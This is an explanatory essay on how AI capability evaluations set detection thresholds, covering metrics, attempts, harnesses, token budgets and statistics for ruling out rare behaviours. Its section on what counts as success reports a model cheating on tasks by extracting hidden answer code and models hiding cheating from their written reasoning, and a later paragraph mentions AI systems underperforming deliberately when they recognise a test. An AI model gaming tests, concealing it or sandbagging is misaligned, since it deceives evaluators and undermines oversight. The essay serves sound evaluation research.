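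The five-to-one ratio shouldn't carry over directly to AI. Most of these studies concerned broad human traits, and the nearly binary results for some steps in subtracting fractions suggest that narrow skills may be different. The history is more useful as a warning that researchers who look for categories tend to find them if they don't also test a continuous alternative.

AI developers release models in families that share training data and methods, and a new generation may be much better than the last. If scores fall into two groups, the groups could therefore reflect two developers or two generations. Testing many checkpoints from the same training run would fill in the gaps between generations. Training models with many random seeds, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, would show whether the groups remain when the developer and the training data are the same.

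If a capability is either present or absent, finer measurement should find very few systems that succeed about half the time on matched tasks. The addition experiment came close to this result at some sizes. If the test creates the threshold, finer measurement should find intermediate success rates, and changing the scoring or difficulty should move the apparent threshold. PassUntil's results on programming and film titles fit this second prediction. Both findings can be correct, since the tasks differ. Both are also consistent with the view that the decision sets the threshold.

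### Why a smooth metric leaves the threshold in place

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass-fail metric but gradually under a finer one. The answer depends on what the measurement is for. A forecaster should prefer the finer metric because it shows progress that the pass-fail metric hides. But the pass-fail metric may be more relevant to someone who uses the system's output, since they may only be able to use a fully correct result.

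Suppose the 30 tokens are a command that attacks a computer, and the command fails if any token is wrong. If a system improves from getting 80% of tokens right to 90%, the count of wrong tokens shows a large improvement, but 96% of its commands still fail. The attack itself requires an exact match, so the researcher's choice of that metric isn't arbitrary. For this reason, Hu and colleagues object to changing the metric, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want.

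The smooth metric is still useful as a warning. While the exact-match score is close to zero, an evaluator can watch the accuracy per token rise and estimate when working commands will become common. The estimate depends on what the attacker can do with a faulty command. If the attacker can find and correct one wrong token, a system with 95% accuracy per token gives a usable command 55% of the time instead of 21%, so the attacker's threshold is lower than one based on exact match.

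## How test design moves the point at which a behaviour appears

An evaluator also decides how many attempts a model gets, how often it must succeed, how long it may work and what software it can use. Any of these choices can move a test's detection threshold, even when the model stays the same. Some have moved it by a factor of ten, while others have hardly moved it.

### The number of attempts

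If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of showing a behaviour on each attempt has about a 10% chance of showing it at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

Allowing more attempts lowers the ability at which a test detects a behaviour. Suppose a behaviour counts as detected when the chance of at least one success reaches 50%, and the chance of success on each attempt follows a logistic curve with a difficulty of 25 and a slope of 1. With one attempt, the threshold is an ability of 25. With ten, each attempt needs only a 6.7% chance of success, so the threshold falls to 22.4. With 100, it falls to about 20. If the slope is 4, going from one attempt to 100 lowers the threshold by only 1.2 units. If a skill is all or nothing and nobody can succeed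 by luck, extra attempts don't help a system that lacks it.

Applying the formula to an average over many tasks gives the wrong answer. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the software tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its overall success rate was about 50%, the formula predicts at least one success on 98% of the tasks if GPT-5 attempts each one six times, METR's usual number. The real figure can't have been much above two-thirds. The tasks were alike only in length, so this split is weak evidence about whether the skills behind them are binary.

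Extra attempts also help less if nobody can tell which one succeeded. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit up to 999 answers to a problem in a single run. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. On most of the benchmarks, a run counted as a success if any answer was right.

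On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 points without it. On FrontierMath the gains were 7.5 and 5.3 points, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also tried counting only the first or the last answer, which lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The best of many attempts is a sensible measure for attacks, because an attacker can usually see when one has worked. It is a poor measure for medical advice, because a patient who receives five different diagnoses doesn't benefit from one of them being right.

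### Required reliability and time horizons

METR's time horizons show how much a result depends on the success rate an evaluator requires. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, or estimates the time where it has no reliable record. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from task length, which serves as the measure of difficulty. The model's time horizon at 50% or 80% is the task length at which the curve crosses that rate. The horizon refers to human working time, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

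The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original set of tasks, the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. Both figures come from the same runs. The first is nearly 11 times the second because the model did comparatively well on long tasks, which made the curve of success rate against task length shallow. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

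The ranking of two models can depend on the required success rate. At 50%, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes, shorter than that of Opus 4.5. At 80%, its horizon was 32 minutes, five minutes longer than that of Opus 4.5. Neither lead is secure, because the 95% intervals for the 50% horizons overlap widely and the difference at 80% is small.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and revised 53 of the existing ones. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The models had not changed, but the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

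Statistical methods also matter more as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

### What counts as a success

An evaluator must also decide how to handle cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

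Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at long tasks. It solves 10 honestly, fails 5 honestly and cheats on the other 15. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 83% if cheating counts as success. The effect on Sol's time horizon was much larger:

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
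| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. There were few long tasks to begin with, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of them. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR already regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable.

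No way of handling the attempts in which Sol cheated shows how it would have done without cheating. Counting them as failures assumes it would have failed every time, and counting them as successes assumes it would always have succeeded. METR therefore relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks.

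AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, often without mentioning it in the written reasoning. An evaluator who counts passes without examining how the model got them may therefore credit it with abilities it hasn't shown. But if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, some of the cheating may be evidence that it can.

### The software around the model

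ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The foundation that runs the benchmark tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

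ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With a cut score of 80%, Astra would have failed at every effort setting with the first harness and passed at every setting with the second, the Provider Adapter. The best scores with each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is still about 36 points. Scores with the Provider Adapter are so close to 100% that evaluators can't tell from them whether more reasoning helps.

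OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the likely cause in July, using GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again every time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the older material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

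OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra are consistent with OpenAI's explanation. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the combinations of game and effort setting that it solved with both harnesses, so the improvement didn't come from more computation.

A change of harness can be mistaken for progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. The new model therefore added about 55 points, and the new harness added another 37.

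Some changes of harness have much smaller effects. In January, METR also replaced the software it used to run its tests. It tried three models on the new tasks with both systems. The 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, and the other two models' horizons changed by about a minute. On the original tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software, but the differences were much smaller than those on ARC-AGI-3. A plausible reason is that METR's two systems gave models much the same tools and memory, while ARC Prize's Standard harness took away something Astra normally relies on.

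### Credit for unfinished attempts

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Evaluators can record whether a model finishes the attack or count the steps it completes. Requiring it to finish is much stricter, because a model with an independent 96% chance of completing each step would finish only about 27% of the time, for the same reason that exact matches are rare in long answers.

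In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. If only finished attacks counted, Opus 4.6 would not have shown the ability, even though it got halfway on average.

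The averages also don't show that most of the six-step difference between the two models comes from the three attempts that Mythos Preview completed. Those attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly better than Opus 4.6's average.

Some steps are much harder than others, so a step count doesn't measure progress in equal units. A model that gets stuck early also can't show whether it could complete later steps. AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI warned that the result didn't necessarily show a weakness in attacking industrial systems.

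In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first checkpoint. Ten attempts provide little evidence about a success rate. The exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and from about 26% to 88% for the second. If the two checkpoints were equally able, chance would divide their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have a four in five chance of detecting a real increase from 30% to 60%.

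The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and this is some other evidence that it was better. The samples are small, but they establish that both checkpoints can finish The Last Ones. Even one genuine completion would be enough, because a model is very unlikely to get through 32 steps by lucky guesses. The claim applies to the test's conditions, in which the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

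### How much computation a model may use

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a model can use on each task, which keeps costs down but ends some attempts too early. Tasks that take people longer generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit affects the longest tasks first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, Mythos Preview and much weaker models would all have fallen below the threshold.

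A larger budget doesn't help equally on every test. McFadyen and colleagues compared the largest budget typical of published tests with a more generous one, and averaged the gains over six models:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
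| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software engineering were small partly because the typical budgets were already large. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is better evidence that larger budgets do not always help, because a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

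The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because the researchers used only 12 problems. The gains also differed a great deal between models. The two oldest stopped improving at smaller budgets, while newer ones generally kept improving as the budget grew.

AISI found the same pattern in its cybersecurity tests. It estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthens the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is rough because, in May, the longest task in the collection took 12 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. The apparent speed of progress therefore depends on the token limit as well as the choice of tasks.

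AISI sometimes keeps the token limit low on purpose. In its May report, it used a limit of 2.5 million tokens even though it knew this understated what models could do, because without the limit models succeeded too often for it to calculate time horizons. GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the limit. A low limit makes the same tasks harder, so the test can distinguish between strong models again, but the result no longer shows what a well-funded attacker could do.

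An attacker might not need much money to run a model with a large token limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular, reports that a run with a 50-million-token limit costs around $10 on average and always less than $60. Models first solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI also gives an illustration in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Under the 10% rule that Irregular and Gekker et al. use as an example, that model would be below the threshold with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one.

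### Fine-tuning and weaker models

Unlike the changes described so far, fine-tuning alters the model's parameters, by training a finished model further on a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used it in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* to study abilities that appear suddenly as models improve. They took saved copies of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and compared the answers the models gave after seeing a few examples in the prompt with those they gave after being fine-tuned on the task.

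They described performance with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, which falls as the model improves, and B is the score from guessing. Performance stays at B until the loss drops below E, and A determines how fast performance rises as the loss falls further. Fine-tuning raised E on both MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and more fine-tuning examples raised it further. Weaker models that scored no better than chance when prompted could therefore beat chance after fine-tuning.

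Snell and colleagues then used the shift to make predictions. They fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted the curve

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. By extending the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt, they could estimate when ordinary prompting would begin to work. On four benchmarks, their estimates of the loss at that point were within 0.1 of the true value. In some cases they could do this using only models trained with a quarter of the computation that the ability eventually required.

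An evaluator who finds no sign of a dangerous ability could use this fine-tuning method to judge whether the ability is likely to appear in the next model. But the 2024 experiments used small models and familiar academic benchmarks, and the researchers already knew that larger models would succeed. The method also needs suitable training examples. MMLU has no proper training set, so the researchers trained on the test questions and used a separate set for measurement.

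### Revealing an ability, adding one, or changing the question

Evaluators who score the same runs in a new way change only the question they are asking. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same work whether METR reported a horizon of 27 minutes or nearly five hours. The same is true of counting steps on The Last Ones, and of the three ways of treating Sol's cheating. The two figures for Opus 4.5 are equally accurate, and which one to use depends on how reliable the model has to be for the job.

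A larger token budget usually reveals an ability, because the model still does all the work and is no longer cut off before it finishes. Preserving a model's own reasoning between actions has a similar effect. However, ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness because it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down, and because it wants to compare all developers' models under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Astra's two scores therefore measure different things, although the second also reveals an ability that the first harness obscured.

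Other changes to a test give the model information or abilities it lacked. On Humanity's Last Exam, telling a model which of its answers were wrong gave it information it couldn't have produced itself. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a tool that executed the programs Astra wrote, which the model couldn't have done alone. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

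Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it might bring out knowledge the model already had or teach it something new, and the finding that more examples shift the threshold further is compatible with both. If a few dozen examples of the answer format are enough, the ability was probably there already, as with the retrained copies of Qwen2.5 that differed mainly in whether they had learned to give a valid answer. A model that needs thousands of worked solutions has probably learned much of the skill from them. Evaluators could also give the same training to a much weaker model. If it then does just as well, the skill probably came mostly from the examples.

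For a danger threshold, whether an attacker could make a change matters more than whether the change reveals an ability or adds one. Anyone who can download a model's parameters can fine-tune it, so a test of that model should include fine-tuning, even if the training teaches it something new. If people can use the model only through a service that doesn't allow fine-tuning, the result from prompting alone is closer to what they could achieve, unless somebody steals the parameters.

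## What a failure to observe a behaviour shows

Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network in three of its first ten attempts. If it had failed all ten, AISI could not have concluded that the model was incapable of the attack. A model that succeeds 20% of the time fails ten independent attempts in a row about 11% of the time, and its results are then the same as those of a model that never succeeds.

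### Why one success outweighs many failures

It is much easier to show that a system has a capability (a rule-in claim) than to show that it lacks one (a rule-out claim). Evaluators only need to see the behaviour once to support a rule-in claim, but to support a rule-out claim they would have to try every prompt, tool and budget that might bring it out. Design choices such as the token limit can decide whether the behaviour appears at all. Failures to observe it only put an upper limit on how often it is likely to occur under the conditions tested. The difficulty of supporting rule-out claims is one reason developers sometimes say only that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability.

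A success counts only if the model didn't cheat, make a lucky guess or benefit from a marking error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this in terms of odds. If a procedure reports a success by mistake with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the system is capable by 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 1%. If a capable system would show the behaviour only very rarely, a failure hardly changes those odds, because an incapable system would have failed too.

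### How much a run of failures rules out

As in the earlier calculation for repeated attempts, a system with a success rate of p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one success.

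| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of missing a behaviour with a 1% rate | Successes in 1,000 uses if the rate is at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% | 259 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% | 3 |

For 30 or more attempts, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

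The 26% bound is the highest true rate that ten failures in ten attempts can't exclude, not an estimate of the true rate. A ten-attempt test will miss a behaviour with a 1% rate about nine times in ten, but that behaviour will still occur about ten times in every 1,000 uses. To exclude a 1% rate, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts, all of them failures.

The number of attempts needed also depends on the required confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to systems trained by trial and error. It calculates that about 45 attempts without an unwanted event are enough to show with 90% confidence that the event's rate is below 5%. For 95% confidence, the formula gives 59 attempts.

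Many published results omit information a reader needs for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one reported zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's figure counted repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's and Google's counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each task for Anthropic and between 5 and 30 for Google. A reported "0%" sets no bound on the true rate unless the number of attempts is also given. It may not mean zero successes, since 4 successes in 1,000 attempts also round to 0%.

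The upper bound on a system's success rate can depend heavily on whether the evaluator counts tasks or attempts. Suppose a system fails all 30 attempts at each of ten tasks. If the 300 attempts were independent, the upper bound would be 1%. But METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on some tasks and failed every time on others of similar length. If all tasks were like that, repeated attempts would add no information, and the evaluator would have only ten independent results. She could conclude only that the system can probably do fewer than 26% of tasks of this kind.

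### When a clean result is strong evidence

How strongly "not observed" supports "not present" depends mostly on the probability, s, that the test would show the behaviour if the system were capable of it. If an incapable system never appears to succeed, a result with no successes multiplies the odds that the system is capable by 1 − s. With even odds before the test and an s of 90%, the probability that the system is capable falls to 9%. With an s of 10%, it falls only to 47%, so the result provides very little evidence of incapability.

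How strongly repeated failures suggest that a system lacks a skill depends on whether capabilities are all or nothing, which is disputed. If they are, and a system with the skill fails only 10% of the time, through slips, then two independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one success. If ability is continuous, a system may succeed only 1% of the time, and ten independent attempts have only about a 10% chance of producing a success.

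Kaur's paper, a preprint from a company's research laboratory, calculates how informative a clean result is, meaning that testers tried to provoke harmful answers from a model and got none. It compares two possible rates of harmful answers, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a public collection called AdvBench, cuts the odds that the higher rate is the true one by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts the odds by only about a quarter. When the higher rate is below roughly 1 in 70,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds.

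Kaur also finds that, at the 1% rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. In 520 answers, an evaluator should expect about five harmful ones at a rate of 1%, and two or three at 0.5%. One harmful answer therefore also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than none would. It still proves that the model can give such an answer, so the asymmetry between successes and failures holds.

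A better test can give much stronger evidence than a longer one. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled tester provokes the harm 90% of the time from a high-risk system and 10% of the time from an acceptable one. One failed attempt by this tester cuts the odds that the system is high-risk by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 results without harm to do the same if high-risk systems produced the harm 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%. But if the tester also succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, a failed attempt would cut the odds by only a third. The strength of the evidence from a failed attempt therefore depends on the tester's success rate against acceptable systems as well as high-risk ones.

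An evaluator could estimate s by running her test on a system known to have the capability. This is easy for ordinary skills, but there may not yet be such a system for the most dangerous ones, in which case s is a matter of judgement.

### Forecasting behaviours too rare to observe

Companies test a model on thousands of queries and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures after release from a small test in which none had occurred. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

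"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" replaces the yes-or-no result for each query with its elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behaviour. A query that the model refuses in almost every sample may still have a probability of one in 10,000. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the paper studies how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases.

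They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, suggests that the highest scores should often fall close to a straight line on this plot. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

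Even when a behaviour never appears in a test, elicitation probabilities can suggest that it will appear in wider use. Suppose the most dangerous query in a typical 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. A straight-line forecast takes the square root of the highest probability for each tenfold increase in queries, giving 10% for 10,000 queries and about 32% for 100,000. An evaluator who took one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have only about a 2% chance of seeing the behaviour, but users who sent 100,000 queries would see it about five times.

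Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on attempts to obtain dangerous chemical and biological information from Claude models. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

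Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate, instead of the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, about three-quarters of the method's predictions of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and the test queries always came from the same source as the later ones. Real users may ask different things, and attackers change their approach when it fails.

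*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how a test can miss rare dangerous prompts. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. If the dangerous prompts are unlike the rest, no line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts will predict them. Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

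One proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to predict. In two artificial settings, this training reduced the average squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 and about 60. The method helps a developer who can retrain the model, but not an outside evaluator who has to judge the model as it is.

Other researchers have made rare behaviours easier to measure directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

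This large rise shows that a single refusal establishes little, but it also depends on the software that judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 attempts per request it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. An evaluator who makes more attempts therefore has to check the few apparent successes more carefully.

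Taking 10,000 samples per request requires a lot of computation, so the researchers also used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. For example, if half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original, the original model's rate is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. But it requires access to the model's parameters, and each estimate applies to only one wording of a request. Harmless-looking rewording sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

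Developers can also replay past conversations with a new model before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes this approach and notes that the estimates apply to the kind of traffic in the sample. It suggests including more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the imbalance. Even that wouldn't reveal a danger that arises only from a new tool or ability, because old conversations may never involve it.

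### How a series of tests can miss a dangerous system

The bounds so far apply to one system and one kind of task. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually have several tests of increasing severity and repeat them as systems improve. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how such a series of tests could fail to detect that a system has passed a danger threshold.

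One model places all tests on a single scale of danger, y, which runs from 0 to 10 in the examples. A test sensitivity function, r(y), describes how good the tests are at detecting danger at each level. The chance that they detect danger within a narrow slice of the scale of width Δ is about r(y) × Δ. If a system's true level is Y, tests above Y detect nothing, and tests below Y may or may not detect danger. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger, so it can be too low but never too high.

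Suppose the danger threshold is T and the system has passed it. The evaluators miss the crossing if the tests detect nothing in any slice between T and Y. To get the chance of this, multiply together the chances of detecting nothing in each slice, (1 − r × Δ). As the slices become narrower, the product approaches

P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from T to Y

The chance of a miss is e^(−S), where S is the sensitivity summed over all the levels between the threshold and the system. The rule of three applies here too, so S must be at least 3 to keep the chance of a miss at or below 5%. Whether 5% is low enough depends on how much harm a miss would do.

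Bova and colleagues set the danger threshold at 5 and let systems advance to 10. They calculated the expected lag, which is how far past the threshold systems get, on average, before the tests detect the crossing. If danger rises by one level a year, a lag of 1.5 means the crossing is detected a year and a half late on average.

| Test sensitivity | Crossings never detected | Expected lag, if detected |
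|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 2 | 0.03% | 1.4 |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 0.5 | 12% | 2.2 |

The lags in the last two rows, and some of the percentages, are not printed in the paper but follow from its formulas.

Weak tests at high levels do the most damage when the tests near the threshold are also mediocre. With a sensitivity of 2 just above the threshold, evaluators detect most crossings before capability reaches the levels where tests are weak. With a sensitivity of 0.5, they often don't, and the share they never detect rises from 8% to 41%. The expected lag falls slightly, from 1.5 to 1.3, because it counts only detected crossings. An evaluator who looked only at how quickly she had detected past crossings could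 therefore think her tests had improved.

Strong tests at high levels alone are not a good substitute. In the last two rows, the evaluators eventually detect most crossings, but they learn little while systems are approaching the threshold and are late to notice when one has passed it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of the best systems and tests of more severe dangers.

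The formula is reliable only if its assumptions hold. It uses a single scale, which cannot represent a system that is dangerous in one way and harmless in another. It also treats detections at different levels as independent, so a software fault that spoiled every test at once would make misses more common than the formula predicts. An AI system may also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, which breaks the independence that all these bounds assume.

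The assumption of no false positives matters especially because the estimate is a maximum. One mistaken success on a test at level 9 would make the estimate at least 9, whatever the results of the other tests. If 100 independent tests each had a 1% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 63%.

Nobody has yet measured r(y) for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and concluded that they couldn't derive sensitivities from the results. The percentages in the table therefore illustrate how misses arise, but they aren't estimates of how often misses happen.

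### A trial in which almost nobody succeeded

Some tests measure what people can do with a system's help, and a negative result from such a test is even harder to interpret. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They worked without human guidance over eight weeks on five tasks chosen for their relevance to biological misuse. One group could use the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other could use only the internet.

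The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with language models greatly reducing the success rate, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it.

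The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language model group would finish, but many fewer did. If language models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would probably have missed it, because at the low completion rate it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

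The result ruled out the effect the researchers had planned to detect. At a completion rate of 40.4%, about 31 people in the language model group would have finished, but only four did. The exact 95% confidence interval for that group's true rate extends up to about 13%. This is good evidence that these models didn't enable a large share of novices to complete the sequence, but weak evidence about whether they helped a few more to do so.

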